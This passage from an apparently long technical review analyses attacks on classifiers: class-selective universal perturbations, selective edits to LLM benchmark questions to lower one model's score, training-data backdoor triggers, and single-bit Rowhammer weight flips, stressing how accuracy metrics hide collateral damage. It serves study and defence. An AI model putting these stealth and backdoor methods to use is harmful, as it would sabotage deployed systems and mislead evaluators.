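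Khan and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 models with one merged pair each and 1,000 with four shattered people each. At one false alarm per 1,000 ordinary pairs, it detected 95.6% of merged pairs and 92.0% of shattered people. The false alarms are also a form of collateral harm. A camera that compares each passer-by with 10,000 archive photographs would raise about ten false alarms per person. At one false alarm per 10,000 pairs, the defence still detected 92.5% of merged pairs, but the camera would still raise about one false alarm per person.

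The defence works less well when the merged people look alike, because the earlier layer may not distinguish them reliably either. An impostor would also naturally choose such people. The defence fails if the attacker also edits the earlier layers.

Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025) found in *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems* that the features of several leading systems lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, and that both attacks work less well on these systems. A plausible reason is that random directions are more often close together when there are fewer dimensions, so the photographs of a shattered person do not scatter as far. The success rates on FaceNet may therefore overstate how well the original attack would work on other systems. But Bowditch and colleagues call this unintended protection a weak defence and propose a way for the attacker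 to overcome it.

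## One perturbation that fools only chosen classes

Shattering or merging faces requires access to the model's weights. An attacker without that access may still be able to alter the model's input images. One way is to use a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) report in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* that the strongest patterns change a network's answer on more than 90% of ImageNet photographs. The attack doesn't change the model, so evaluators have to add the pattern to the test images to measure the damage.

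According to the survey, a pattern that harms only some classes is stealthier than one that harms them all, because a system that fails on nearly everything soon attracts attention. It suits an attacker who has to add the same pattern to every image, for example because there is no time to check what each one shows. A backdoor trigger is also a fixed pattern, but it works only on a model that the attacker has already tampered with.

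### Two goals in one pattern

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, designed a class-discriminative universal adversarial perturbation. The attacker chooses a group of target classes and looks for a pattern δ that meets two goals. With F as the classifier, they are

F(x + δ) ≠ F(x) for most images x from the target classes

F(x + δ) = F(x) for most images x from the other classes

On a scale of 0 to 255, the perturbation could change each pixel value by at most 10 for the small CIFAR photographs and 15 for ImageNet.

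The goals conflict because a pattern computed only from images of the target classes also fools the network on the other classes. Zhang and colleagues did not explain why, but their later survey suggests a reason. A universal perturbation has features of its own that can dominate the photograph it is added to. One designed to make networks classify images as "sea lion" even looks somewhat like a sea lion. A pattern that dominates photographs of one class is likely to dominate photographs of others too.

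Their method therefore uses a separate loss for each kind of image and adjusts the pattern to reduce the weighted sum:

total loss = α × target loss term + β × non-target loss term

The non-target term is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which grows as the network's output moves away from its original prediction. The target term is the margin by which the originally predicted class outscores the runner-up. It drops to zero once the prediction changes, so the image no longer influences the pattern.

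This limit was essential for keeping collateral loss down. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 equally common classes, Zhang and colleagues tried an unbounded cross-entropy term for the target images. Target accuracy loss rose from 48.80 to 60.40 points, but collateral loss rose from 17.31 to 50.50.

The last ingredient is balanced sampling. Half of the images in each training batch come from the target classes, however rare those classes are.

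### A gap of 31 points

Zhang and colleagues measure the absolute accuracy drop for the target classes and for the other classes, which are the same as the target and collateral accuracy losses. They subtract the second from the first to get the accuracy-drop gap. A larger gap is meant to indicate a better attack.

The main comparison targeted five of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. Without the pattern, the network's accuracy was 65.20% on those five classes and 70.43% on the other 95. The table gives losses in percentage points, and its last column follows from the identity relating overall, target and collateral loss.

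| How the pattern was trained | Target loss | Collateral loss | Gap | Target share of new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target classes only | 63.20 | 53.67 | 9.53 | 6% |
| All classes in natural proportions, equal weights | 8.00 | 1.79 | 6.21 | 19% |
| Natural proportions, target term weighted 19 times | 48.20 | 19.43 | 28.77 | 12% |
| Balanced sampling, equal weights | 48.80 | 17.31 | 31.49 | 13% |

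Training the perturbation on the target classes alone almost wiped out accuracy on them, but it lowered accuracy on the other classes nearly as much. The full method, in the last row, lowered accuracy by 14 points less on the target classes and 36 points less on the others.

That is a large improvement, but most of the new errors are still outside the target classes. The five target classes make up 5% of the 10,000 test images, so their 48.80-point accuracy drop adds about 244 errors. The 17.31-point drop in the other 95 classes adds about 1,644. Together, these errors lower overall accuracy from about 70% to 51%.

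The target classes start at 65.20% accuracy. Even if a pattern reduced this to zero, most new errors would fall on those classes only if the collateral loss were below 3.4 points.

The gap and the target share also rank the methods differently. Training on natural proportions with equal weights has the smallest gap but the highest target share. It is a poor attack because it leaves most target images unharmed, but it shows the effect of weighting errors inside and outside the target equally. Balanced sampling gives each target image 19 times the weight of any other image. The gap has a similar bias because it treats the two groups as if they were the same size.

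Balanced sampling itself lowered collateral loss by only 2.1 points compared with weighting the target term by a factor of 19. Zhang and colleagues report the same balanced setup twice, with collateral losses of 17.31 and 16.54 points, so some of that advantage may be due to chance.

### Larger and smaller targets

The same method produces very different target shares depending on how much of the data the target classes make up. The table compares attacks on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-20) with attacks on groups of three similar ImageNet classes (ResNet-152).

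| Target classes | Share of test images | Target loss | Collateral loss | Gap | Target share of new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, cats and dogs | 30% | 82.3 | 15.9 | 66.3 | 69% |
| Birds, deer and frogs | 30% | 79.3 | 21.4 | 57.9 | 61% |
| Airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer | 50% | 81.5 | 10.2 | 71.2 | 89% |
| All except horses, ships and trucks | 70% | 81.3 | 4.7 | 76.7 | 98% |
| Aircraft (ImageNet) | 0.3% | 78.7 | 16.1 | 62.6 | 1.5% |
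| Sharks (ImageNet) | 0.3% | 61.3 | 12.9 | 48.4 | 1.4% |
| Space objects (ImageNet) | 0.3% | 36.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 0.7% |

The attack on cars, cats and dogs and the attack on aircraft have similar gaps, but more than two thirds of the first attack's new errors are on target images, compared with one in 70 of the second's. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the aircraft attack adds 118 errors among 150 aircraft images and about 8,000 among the other images. The aircraft attack had the widest gap in the ImageNet tests.

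The attack on seven CIFAR-10 classes is the most selective in the table, but it lowers overall accuracy by 58 points. The ImageNet attacks lower it by 13 to 17 points, almost entirely through collateral loss. All of these attacks show up in overall accuracy if someone measures it on the altered images. They are harder to notice than a pattern that fools the network on 90% of images, but an operator who checked a few hundred answers would still notice the drop.

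The gap also depends on which classes are targeted. When Zhang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-100's groups of five related classes, one group at a time, the gap on ResNet-56 ranged from 6.6 points for flowers to 55.5 for large natural outdoor scenes. Even for the outdoor scenes, only 23% of the new errors were on target images. On ImageNet, the smallest gap was 1.5 points, for space objects on VGG-16. That perturbation may not have been selective at all, because with 150 target images, the standard error of the target accuracy alone is about 4 points.

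### What the gap leaves out

The difference between the two accuracy losses also doesn't show how large each one is. An attack that lowers accuracy by 31.5 points on the target and not at all on other classes has the same gap as the CIFAR-100 attack, which also causes errors on other classes.

The collateral figure is an average over the non-target classes. An average loss of 17.31 points could mean that all 95 classes lost about 17 points, or that 23 of them failed completely and the rest lost nothing. The second case would look much like an attack on 28 classes. Errors may well cluster, because universal perturbations do not affect all classes equally. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) attacks remote-sensing classifiers by adding artificial fog to images. The wrong answers concentrated in a few classes, and the pattern of errors varied between networks.

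Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In the ImageNet tests, an attack counts as a success whether the model labels a frog as another kind of frog or as an aircraft. Collateral errors are counted the same way, so a gap between two accuracy losses doesn't show which loss does more harm.

Noise alone probably doesn't explain the 16.1 points of accuracy that ResNet-152 lost on non-target classes under its own pattern, although Zhang and colleagues argue that some collateral loss is inevitable because the pattern adds noise to every image. When they added a pattern made for VGG-16 to ResNet-152's input images, under the same limit on pixel changes, accuracy on non-target classes fell by only 0.02 points. They list VGG-16's clean accuracy beside this result, so they may have calculated the loss from that lower starting point. If so, the true loss would be about 6.7 points, which is still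 less than half of what ResNet-152 lost under its own pattern. Much of the collateral loss therefore seems to come from the features that make the pattern effective on its target.

### Choosing the wrong label too

A CD-UAP attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also choose which wrong answer the model gives, such as "turn left ahead" for "turn right ahead" signs. They call this chosen label the sink class. The target part of the loss now has two terms, one to lower the original class's score and one to raise the sink class's score until it is the highest by a set margin.

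Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that forcing a particular label on an individual image requires only slightly larger changes than causing just any error, and that the difference shrinks as the number of pixels grows. The success rate can still depend heavily on which label is chosen. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), a universal attack on CIFAR-100 made networks classify images as "bicycle" 93.6% of the time on average, but as "road" only 40.5% of the time.

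Benz and colleagues score their attack by the share of images that the network classifies as the sink class, measured separately for the targeted source class and for the other classes. The table gives their averages over ten pairs of source and sink classes.

| Dataset | Network | Target images sent to the sink class | Non-target images sent to the sink class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 81.7% | 24.7% |
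| German traffic signs | VGG-16 | 86.7% | 1.2% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | ResNet-50 | 95.9% | 26.6% |
| Household objects (YCB) | ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 31.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 73.4% | 16.7% |

On ImageNet, the average attack moves about 37 of the 50 target images into the sink class, along with about 8,300 others. Traffic signs are the exception, since 63% of the images sent to the sink class would be targets if all 43 kinds of sign were equally common. Benz and colleagues suggest that signs are easier because signs of the same kind look so alike.

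Like an attack success rate, the last column counts only inputs misclassified as the chosen label, so it can understate collateral accuracy loss. The low figure for traffic signs favors an attacker, but it doesn't show that the network still classifies the other signs correctly.

*Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) instead uses a "leakage rate", the share of all non-source images that the network misclassifies with the pattern added. This rate counts every kind of error, but it also includes mistakes the network would have made without the pattern. For the CIFAR-100 attack above, the leakage rate would be about 47%, although the collateral loss is 17 points.

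Benz and colleagues also varied the weight on the non-target loss, which they had set to 1 in their main experiments. In an ImageNet test that turned photocopiers into castles, doubling the weight reduced the share of non-target images sent to the sink class from 21.4% to 9.0%. Success on photocopiers fell only from 94% to 90%. At a weight of 10, the attack stopped working altogether. The main results therefore don't show the least collateral damage the method can cause, though even 9.0% is about 4,500 images, compared with the 45 photocopiers sent to the same class. Doubling the weight reduced success more on CIFAR-10, where the success rate for turning deer into frogs fell from 84.6% to 70.8%.

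They also printed physical patches. In their photographs, the patch changes the network's classification of the target object but not of another object. In their measurements, though, a patch designed to make the network classify coffee mugs as chocolate sauce did so for 96.0% of mugs and also for 41.6% of non-target images. For the other two patches, the non-target figures were 42.7% and 44.9%.

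A more recent attack on pathology models, described in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), avoids much of the problem because the attacker knows the class of each tissue sample. The attacker makes one pattern for each class and adds it only to images from that class. Other images stay unaltered, so collateral loss is necessarily zero. The paper also reports that each pattern has little effect on other tissue types, which would matter if the attacker picked the wrong images. Attacking only images of a known class is easier than adding one pattern to everything, so the result is not clear evidence that the conflict between Zhang and colleagues' two goals has become less severe.

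### Fooling one model and sparing another

An attack can also target only some models, so that the same altered image fools one classifier while another still classifies it correctly. Target accuracy loss is then the drop in accuracy for the models the attacker wants to fool, and collateral accuracy loss is the drop for the models the attacker wants to leave unaffected, both measured on the same altered inputs.

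Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, tested this on networks that read handwritten digits. The networks had the same design and training data and differed only in the random numbers from which training started. For each image, the attacker chooses the answer each network should give, then adjusts the image to reduce the total squared distance between the networks' outputs and those answers.

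There are 15 ways to choose which of four networks to fool. For each of 25 images of the digit 0, Khan, Yi and colleagues made the chosen networks classify the image as 9 in all 15 cases, while the remaining networks still classified it as 0. Only 14 of the cases test selectivity, because the other one fools all four networks. The result is surprising for such similar networks, although the digits are simple and the experiment was small.

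The attack's calculation included the spared networks, so their good performance does not show that the attack would spare others. In an experiment that fooled one network and spared a second, a third network that the attacker had not considered gave the correct answer an average confidence of 0.778, compared with 0.843 under an ordinary attack on one network. The selective attack may have harmed the third network more, though with only 25 images the difference could be chance. Average confidence also doesn't show how many images the third network misclassified.

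Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, applied the idea to language models. They made small edits to 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and compared three models of similar size. Under their strict criterion, an edit succeeds if the target model changes from right to wrong while the others stay right. An attacker could use such edits to make a competitor's model look worse on a public test.

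For the whole test, they call an attack selective if the target's change in accuracy differs from that of the other models by more than 0.10, or about 29 questions. Ordinary attacks rarely produced an average difference above 0.05. They then changed the search to check each edit against all the models, and report attacks that lowered only the target's score and changed the models' ranking.

The threshold of 0.10 has the same weakness as the accuracy-drop gap, because an attack that lowers the target's score by 30 points and the others' by 19 would still meet it. For models of different sizes from the same family, Dubrovsky and colleagues instead call an attack selective if the smaller model outscores the larger one afterwards. This depends heavily on how close the two scores were before the attack, since a change of one or two answers would be enough if they were almost tied.

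The clearest improvement in sparing a chosen model comes from work on data protection. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) alters images so that one authorised model, the one to spare, can still use them, while all other models, the targets, cannot. On ImageNet, an authorised ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 80.2%, while the other models dropped to about 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

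The method exploits the fact that a network's first layer hardly responds to some changes in its input. If W is the matrix for that layer and δ is the alteration, then

W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ

If Wδ is close to zero, the rest of the network receives almost the same signal as before. Wang and colleagues calculate the directions in which this holds for the authorised model and add random changes along them. Other models have different weights, so the same changes disrupt their first layers. Unlike the method of Khan, Yi and colleagues, this one doesn't require access to the models it is meant to fool.

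It would make a poor covert attack because the changes are very large. At the strength that gave these results, the root-mean-square change to a pixel equals the full brightness range. Wang and colleagues deliberately make the images unreadable to people.

Their scoring rule allows the authorised model to lose at most ρ in accuracy and requires it to outperform every other model by more than γ on the altered data. The first limit bounds collateral loss directly, which the accuracy-drop gap does not. The second doesn't measure damage to the other models, since a model that was already that far behind on the original images could meet it without losing any accuracy. In the ImageNet test, the other models' accuracy was near 0.1%, so there is little doubt that they failed.

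*Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations* (2026) has the same aim, which it calls "selective utility", but trains an encoder and decoder to rewrite each image. It does not consider an adversary who trains a model to undo the changes. Wang and colleagues did test retrained models and attempts to reconstruct the images, and report that unauthorised models still failed.

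## Hidden triggers and flipped memory bits

Unlike a universal perturbation, a backdoor trigger doesn't have to be added to every input, so in principle a backdoored model could classify ordinary inputs exactly as before. Some attacks come close to this in simulation, but the same attacks can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs much more on real hardware.

### What the two standard scores leave out

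Research on triggers goes back to *BadNets* (2017), in which Tianyu Gu and colleagues made a classifier label stop signs with a sticker on them as speed-limit signs. Papers on such attacks usually report clean accuracy, whose drop is the collateral loss, and the attack success rate, which here means the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's label.

Clean accuracy can hide the loss of a whole class, as it did with the trucks in Dahme's experiment with a redundant trigger. It also doesn't show why the model misclassified an ordinary input. Some ordinary inputs may resemble the trigger closely enough to set off the backdoor. These errors lower clean accuracy like any others, but an evaluator can look for them by counting the new errors that have the attacker's label.

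Both scores leave out inputs that carry the trigger but that the attacker doesn't want to affect. If the sticker is meant to affect only stop signs, a yield sign with the sticker is a non-target input. Clean accuracy excludes it because it has the sticker, and the success rate excludes it because it isn't a stop sign. Even if the model labelled every sign with a sticker as a speed limit, neither score would change. To measure this collateral loss, an evaluator has to add the trigger to inputs from the other classes and compare accuracy on them before and after the attack.

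The success rate also needs a baseline from the original model, because the trigger may fool that model too. Some studies count test images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, so with ten equally common classes, a perfect, unattacked model would have a success rate of 10%.

### Stronger training triggers

An attacker who poisons training data can choose how strong the trigger is in the planted examples. The strength of the trigger used on the deployed model may be fixed, for example by the size of sticker that fits on a sign. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stronger training trigger strengthens the backdoor only up to a point, while clean accuracy keeps improving.

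They analyse a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of the total decides between two classes, which are centred on μ and −μ. The attacker takes a fraction φ of the training set, all from the −μ class, adds a trigger αv to each example and reverses its label. Here v is the trigger's direction and α its strength. If training minimises squared error and the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the classifier's weight along the trigger direction is approximately

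h(α) = φb(1 + 2(1 − φ)a)α / [1 + a + φb(1 + (1 − φ)a)α²]

The value of a is higher when the classes are easier to tell apart, and b is higher when ordinary inputs vary little along the trigger direction. As α increases, the weight rises to a peak and then falls towards zero, because the numerator grows with α and the denominator with α².

The fall makes sense because the trigger's effect on a planted example is its strength times the weight. If the training trigger is very strong, a small weight can fit the planted examples, but with that small weight, a test trigger of fixed strength has little effect.

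With a = b = 1 and φ = 5%, the formula becomes 0.145α / (2 + 0.0975α²), which peaks at α = √(2/0.0975), or about 4.5. Both a and b equal 1 if, for example, ordinary inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction, each class centre is one unit from the origin and training puts almost no penalty on large weights. The table applies Flynn and colleagues' equations to this case, with two training examples per feature and a test trigger of strength 3.

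| Training trigger strength | Weight along trigger | Success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 31% | 69.3% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 39% | 69.3% |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 51% | 70.1% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 45% | 71.0% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 37% | 71.5% |

The 31% in the top row is the classifier's ordinary error rate, since it has learned nothing about the trigger.

Without any poisoning, clean accuracy would be 71.8%, so the rise in the last column means the collateral loss shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.3 as the trigger gets stronger. At strength zero, the planted examples are just mislabelled inputs, and fitting them pulls the classifier away from the real difference between the classes. A strong trigger lets the classifier fit them separately.

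The steady rise depends on limited data. With unlimited data, clean accuracy in this example would start at 84.1%, dip to 82.7% at a strength of 4.5 and then recover. Flynn and colleagues trace the rise to random error in the learned weights, which matters when there are about as many features as training examples.

They found the same pattern in a ResNet-18 neural network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned. Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger, while attack success peaked and then declined. A researcher who tests only one training strength could misjudge the attack. The strongest training trigger does the least collateral damage, but a weaker one can make a more dangerous backdoor, so clean accuracy and attack success have to be measured on the same model.

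### Triggers that occur in ordinary images

Flynn and colleagues also found that attacks work best when the trigger lies along a direction in which ordinary data vary little. Few ordinary images should then resemble such a trigger. Clean-image backdoors lack this advantage, because the attacker, such as a dishonest annotator, can change the labels of training images but not the images themselves.

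In a clean-image backdoor attack, the trigger must be a feature that some training images already have, such as a particular background colour. The attacker relabels images with that feature, and the model learns to connect it with the attacker's label. Some test images from the same population also have the feature, so the model may misclassify them. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods often lost more than 8 points of clean accuracy, averaged over six datasets, to get success rates above 50%. Relabelling more images strengthened the backdoor but also tended to increase the number of ordinary images that set it off.

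Their own method looks for a feature that is easy to detect and has little to do with the image's class, so that the model can learn it from very few examples. On CIFAR-10, the attacker relabels 0.5% of the images outside the chosen class, or 225 of 45,000. The success rate was 97.9%, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. Ordinary images with the feature still trigger the attack, but there are few of them. If the feature is equally common in the test set, it would appear in about 45 of the 9,000 test images outside the chosen class. Misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by 0.45 points, which is roughly consistent with the reported drop.

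The test behind the success rate favours the attacker, because the program that adds the trigger to an image also receives the image's true class. An attacker would usually know what is in their own photograph, but an automated attack would have to predict the class.

Xu and colleagues also report a case where the average partly conceals damage to one class. They tested an older method, CIB, on photographs that can contain several kinds of object, and scored the model by mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks images that contain an object above those that don't. On one dataset, the model attacked with CIB scored 91.8 over all classes but 74.8 for the class whose images CIB had relabelled. With their own method, the scores were 93.9 and 93.5. Their method therefore caused less collateral loss on this task, but it also had a lower success rate, 67.5% compared with 87.5% for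 CIB.

### Which images count after a bit flip

Attacks that flip bits in a model's stored weights can also work without a trigger, as Zehavi and Shamir's weight edits did. T-BFA, by Rakin and colleagues, targets a whole class, while TA-LBF, from *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, targets one image. Both papers report accuracy after the attack, but they exclude different images from that measurement.

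When Rakin and colleagues measure accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the version of T-BFA designed to spare other classes, they leave out the whole source class, because the attack is supposed to misclassify it, and the 500 images from other classes that they used to choose which bits to flip. The remaining 8,500 images are the right set for measuring collateral loss, because they are all non-target inputs that the attack hasn't used. In the main comparison, accuracy on these images was 88.3%, compared with 91.9% for the original model. This suggests a collateral loss of about 3.6 points, although the 91.9% covers all ten classes.

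An operator testing all ten classes would see a much larger drop, because 99.3% of the source class is misclassified. Overall accuracy would be about 0.9 × 88.3%, or 79.5%, more than 12 points below the original.

Leaving out the source class also changes how T-BFA compares with other attacks. Rakin and colleagues report higher accuracy for T-BFA than for TBT, an earlier trigger-based attack that left the model with 82.0% accuracy. But TBT is meant to preserve accuracy on all ten classes, so its score covers all of them. T-BFA leaves the model more accurate than TBT does on the inputs each attack is meant to spare, but less accurate on the whole test set.

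The 88.3% is also the best result among the class pairs tested, and some of the other attacks destroyed most of the accuracy they were supposed to preserve. Depending on the attacked class and the target label, average accuracy on the other images ranged from 31.3% to 88.3% for this network, a ResNet-20, and from 48.3% to 90.1% for a VGG-11.

On ImageNet, one class is only 0.1% of the images, so Rakin and colleagues kept all 50,000 in the test. The attack that makes the model classify hens as geese lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.2% to 59.5% on average. Of the roughly 4,900 new errors, at most 50, or about 1%, can be hens, even though the model classified every hen in the success test as a goose. Accuracy fell by 17 points on a ResNet-34 and by 38 on the much smaller MobileNet-V2.

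TA-LBF does far less damage on ImageNet. Its accuracy score excludes the attacked image and the auxiliary images (128 for CIFAR-10 and 512 for ImageNet) that the attacker uses to find bits to flip without changing other predictions. The table gives results for 8-bit ResNets, averaged over 1,000 separate attacks, all successful.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | New errors per attack, other than the target |
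|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 88.20% | about 390 |
| ImageNet | 69.50% | 69.41% | about 45 |

Leaving out one attacked image hardly affects the score, but leaving out the auxiliary images can. The researchers were right to exclude them, because if the attacked model classified all 512 correctly, including them would raise its ImageNet accuracy to 69.7%. This is above the original 69.5%, so the measured collateral loss would disappear.

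Although the accuracy loss on ImageNet is small, the target accounts for only about 2% of the new errors there, and about 0.25% on CIFAR-10.

### One flipped bit in software

Flipping several chosen bits in real memory is difficult, so researchers have tried flipping only one. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a single-bit attack called OneFlip. Across four datasets, its average success rate was 99.6%, with an average accuracy loss of 0.06 points.

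OneFlip changes a last-layer weight that connects one internal feature to one class. The feature adds its value times the weight to that class's score. In an example from the paper, the flip doubles the weight from 0.75 to 1.5, and the trigger raises the feature's value from 0.1 to 10. The flip therefore adds 0.075 (0.1 × 0.75) to the class's score for an ordinary image and 7.5 (10 × 0.75) for an image with the trigger. Collateral loss should be small if few ordinary images activate the feature strongly.

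The measured accuracy losses averaged 0.01 points on CIFAR-10, 0.05 on CIFAR-100, 0.16 on German traffic signs and 0.003 on ImageNet. Li and colleagues included only combinations of weight and trigger that succeeded on all of the attacker's 1,024 images and lowered accuracy on them by at most 0.1 points, which is a net loss of one image. A real attacker could apply the same filter, so the averages are a fair estimate of what an attacker could achieve under these conditions, but not of the loss from a random bit flip.

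According to Li and colleagues' reproduction instructions, the attacker's CIFAR-10 images come from the test set and stay in it for the final scores. TA-LBF's evaluation excludes such images. The overlap probably makes little difference here, because the attacker's images are only about a tenth of the test set.

Li and colleagues also tested the trigger and the flipped bit separately. On CIFAR-10, the model assigned 14.3% of images to the chosen class with only the trigger and 10.2% with only the flipped bit. About 10% of images belong to that class anyway, so the backdoor's success depends on combining the two.

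The flip's effect without a trigger roughly measures accidental activation. On CIFAR-100, where each class makes up 1% of the images, the model put 1.27% of ordinary images in the chosen class. That is an excess of about 27 images in 10,000, but accuracy fell by only about five images in 10,000. The model may already have misclassified most of those 27 images, and the accuracy loss alone could easily miss answers that change from one wrong label to another. Uneven numbers of suitable weights per class could also explain part of the excess.

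Whether a defence seems to work depends on which attacks are counted. After Li and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 model for one more pass through the data, the average success rate over all their combinations was 13.3%, about the same as with the trigger alone, but the best combination still succeeded 99.9% of the time. The average therefore understates the danger, though the maximum may overstate it, because an attacker would have to find that combination without knowing the new weights.

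OneFlip targets weights stored as 32-bit numbers, but many deployed models use 8-bit weights to save memory. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, Luo and Zeng, 2025) introduces SOLEFLIP, an attack on these 8-bit models, and reports an average success rate of 98.9% and an average accuracy loss of 0.0%. Since the loss is given to one decimal place, the true average could be almost 0.05 percentage points, or five images in 10,000. Gains on some models could also cancel losses on others.

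### The same attacks on real memory chips

These accuracy figures assume that only the chosen bit changes. Li and colleagues flipped bits in real memory, but their published code reproduces the CIFAR-10 scores in software. In a real chip, the disturbance that flips the chosen bit can also flip nearby bits. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage on three commercial memory chips, labelled A, B and C.

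They tested OneFlip, Don't Knock and their own attack, ROBBIN, on models that classify CIFAR-10 images. Don't Knock is an earlier attack on 8-bit models that flips one chosen bit in each affected block of memory. ROBBIN takes each chip's unintended flips into account when choosing where to put the weights. The losses in the table are calculated from the clean accuracies that Roy and colleagues report for the original models.

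| Attack and chip | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Collateral loss (points) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneFlip, B | ResNet-20, 32-bit | 90.2% | 77.7% | 12.5 | 83.2% |
| OneFlip, C | ResNet-20, 32-bit | 90.2% | 64.2% | 26.0 | 66.7% |
| OneFlip, A | VGG-16, 32-bit | 93.3% | 75.2% | 18.1 | 77.3% |
| OneFlip, B | VGG-16, 32-bit | 93.3% | 52.5% | 40.8 | 85.6% |
| OneFlip, C | VGG-16, 32-bit | 93.3% | 66.7% | 26.6 | 70.1% |
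| Don't Knock, all three | ResNet-20, 8-bit | 90.7% | 80.4% | 10.3 | 83.1–87.0% |
| Don't Knock, all three | VGG-16, 8-bit | 93.6% | 91.8% | 1.8 | 62.8–63.1% |
| ROBBIN, all three | ResNet-20, 32-bit | 90.2% | about 85% | about 5 | about 90% |
| ROBBIN, all three | ResNet-20, 8-bit | 90.7% | 85.4% | 5.3 | about 90% |
| ROBBIN, all three | VGG-16, 8-bit | 93.6% | 91.4% | 2.2 | above 90% |

OneFlip also worked well on chip A with the ResNet-20, because relatively few of that chip's cells flip. On the other chips, the results were very different from those in software. When Li and colleagues tested OneFlip in software on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 0.01 points. On real chips, it fell by 18 to 41 points. An operator would almost certainly notice such a large drop, and the backdoor also became less reliable.

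Roy and colleagues were comparing OneFlip with their own attack, so the details of the test matter. They used the same trigger size and position for every method, while Li and colleagues let the trigger's shape vary. Fixing the trigger may have lowered OneFlip's success rate, but it can't explain the loss of clean accuracy, because ordinary test images contain no trigger. Roy and colleagues also disturbed the memory in the same way for every attack. A gentler or more precise method might cause fewer unintended flips, and so a smaller loss of accuracy from OneFlip.

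Roy and colleagues report that ROBBIN has a success rate close to 90% and accuracy above 83% on all three chips. This minimum accuracy is hard to interpret without the original score. The 32-bit VGG-16 started at 93.3%, so it could have lost up to 10 points. ROBBIN causes far less damage than OneFlip did on most of these chips, but its collateral loss is still much larger than the hundredths of a point reported for one-bit attacks in software.

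The damage may also be uneven across classes. When searching for places to put the weights, ROBBIN requires overall accuracy to stay above a threshold but sets no minimum for individual classes. The flips push the model towards the attacker's label, so it would be useful to know how many of the newly misclassified ordinary images are given that label.

On ImageNet, ROBBIN lowered an 8-bit ResNet-50's accuracy from 88.8% to 84.9%, with a success rate of 97.7%. The starting accuracy is surprisingly high, since the ResNet-50 in the data-protection study by Wang, Ma and colleagues scored 80.3%. Roy and colleagues may have counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's top few guesses. If so, the drop in first-guess accuracy could be larger than 3.9 points.

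### How much the trigger does without the flips

The trigger alone accounts for much of ROBBIN's success rate. When Roy and colleagues kept the ResNet-20's weights away from vulnerable memory cells on chip B, no bits flipped and clean accuracy recovered, but the trigger still produced the attacker's label 62% of the time on the 8-bit model and 49% on the 32-bit one. With the flips, the rates were 95% and 90%, so the flips added 33 and 41 percentage points.

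The attacker optimised the trigger patch to push images towards the chosen class, so it is partly a universal perturbation in its own right. This effect might account for almost all of Don't Knock's success rate of about 63% on the VGG-16. Roy and colleagues don't give the trigger-only rate for that network, so the backdoor's contribution is unknown.

How selective the attack is depends partly on how much the bit flips raise its success rate. For the 32-bit ResNet-20, the flips raised success on triggered images by about 41 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by about 5.2 points. If accuracy on triggered images fell by the same 41 points, those images would account for half of the new errors only if about one input in nine carried the trigger. Triggers have to be rare to escape notice, so in practice nearly all of the new errors would be on ordinary inputs. The same calculation for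 OneFlip in software on CIFAR-10 gives about one input in 9,000.

### Accuracy after the attack and accuracy lost

*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) applied ROBBIN's method to models that run on a graphics processor sharing memory with the main processor. It reports an average clean accuracy of 86.3% and success rate of 88.9% across six models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Bits flipped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Collateral loss (points) | Success rate |
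|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 8-bit | 70 | 90.5% | 82.8% | 7.7 | 89.7% |
| VGG-16, 8-bit | 319 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 0.5 | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit | 1,513 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 3.6 | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20, 32-bit | 359 | 91.3% | 85.0% | 6.3 | 90.0% |
| VGG-16, 32-bit | 496 | 93.3% | 85.9% | 7.4 | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50, 32-bit | 1,701 | 96.1% | 85.1% | 11.0 | 88.7% |

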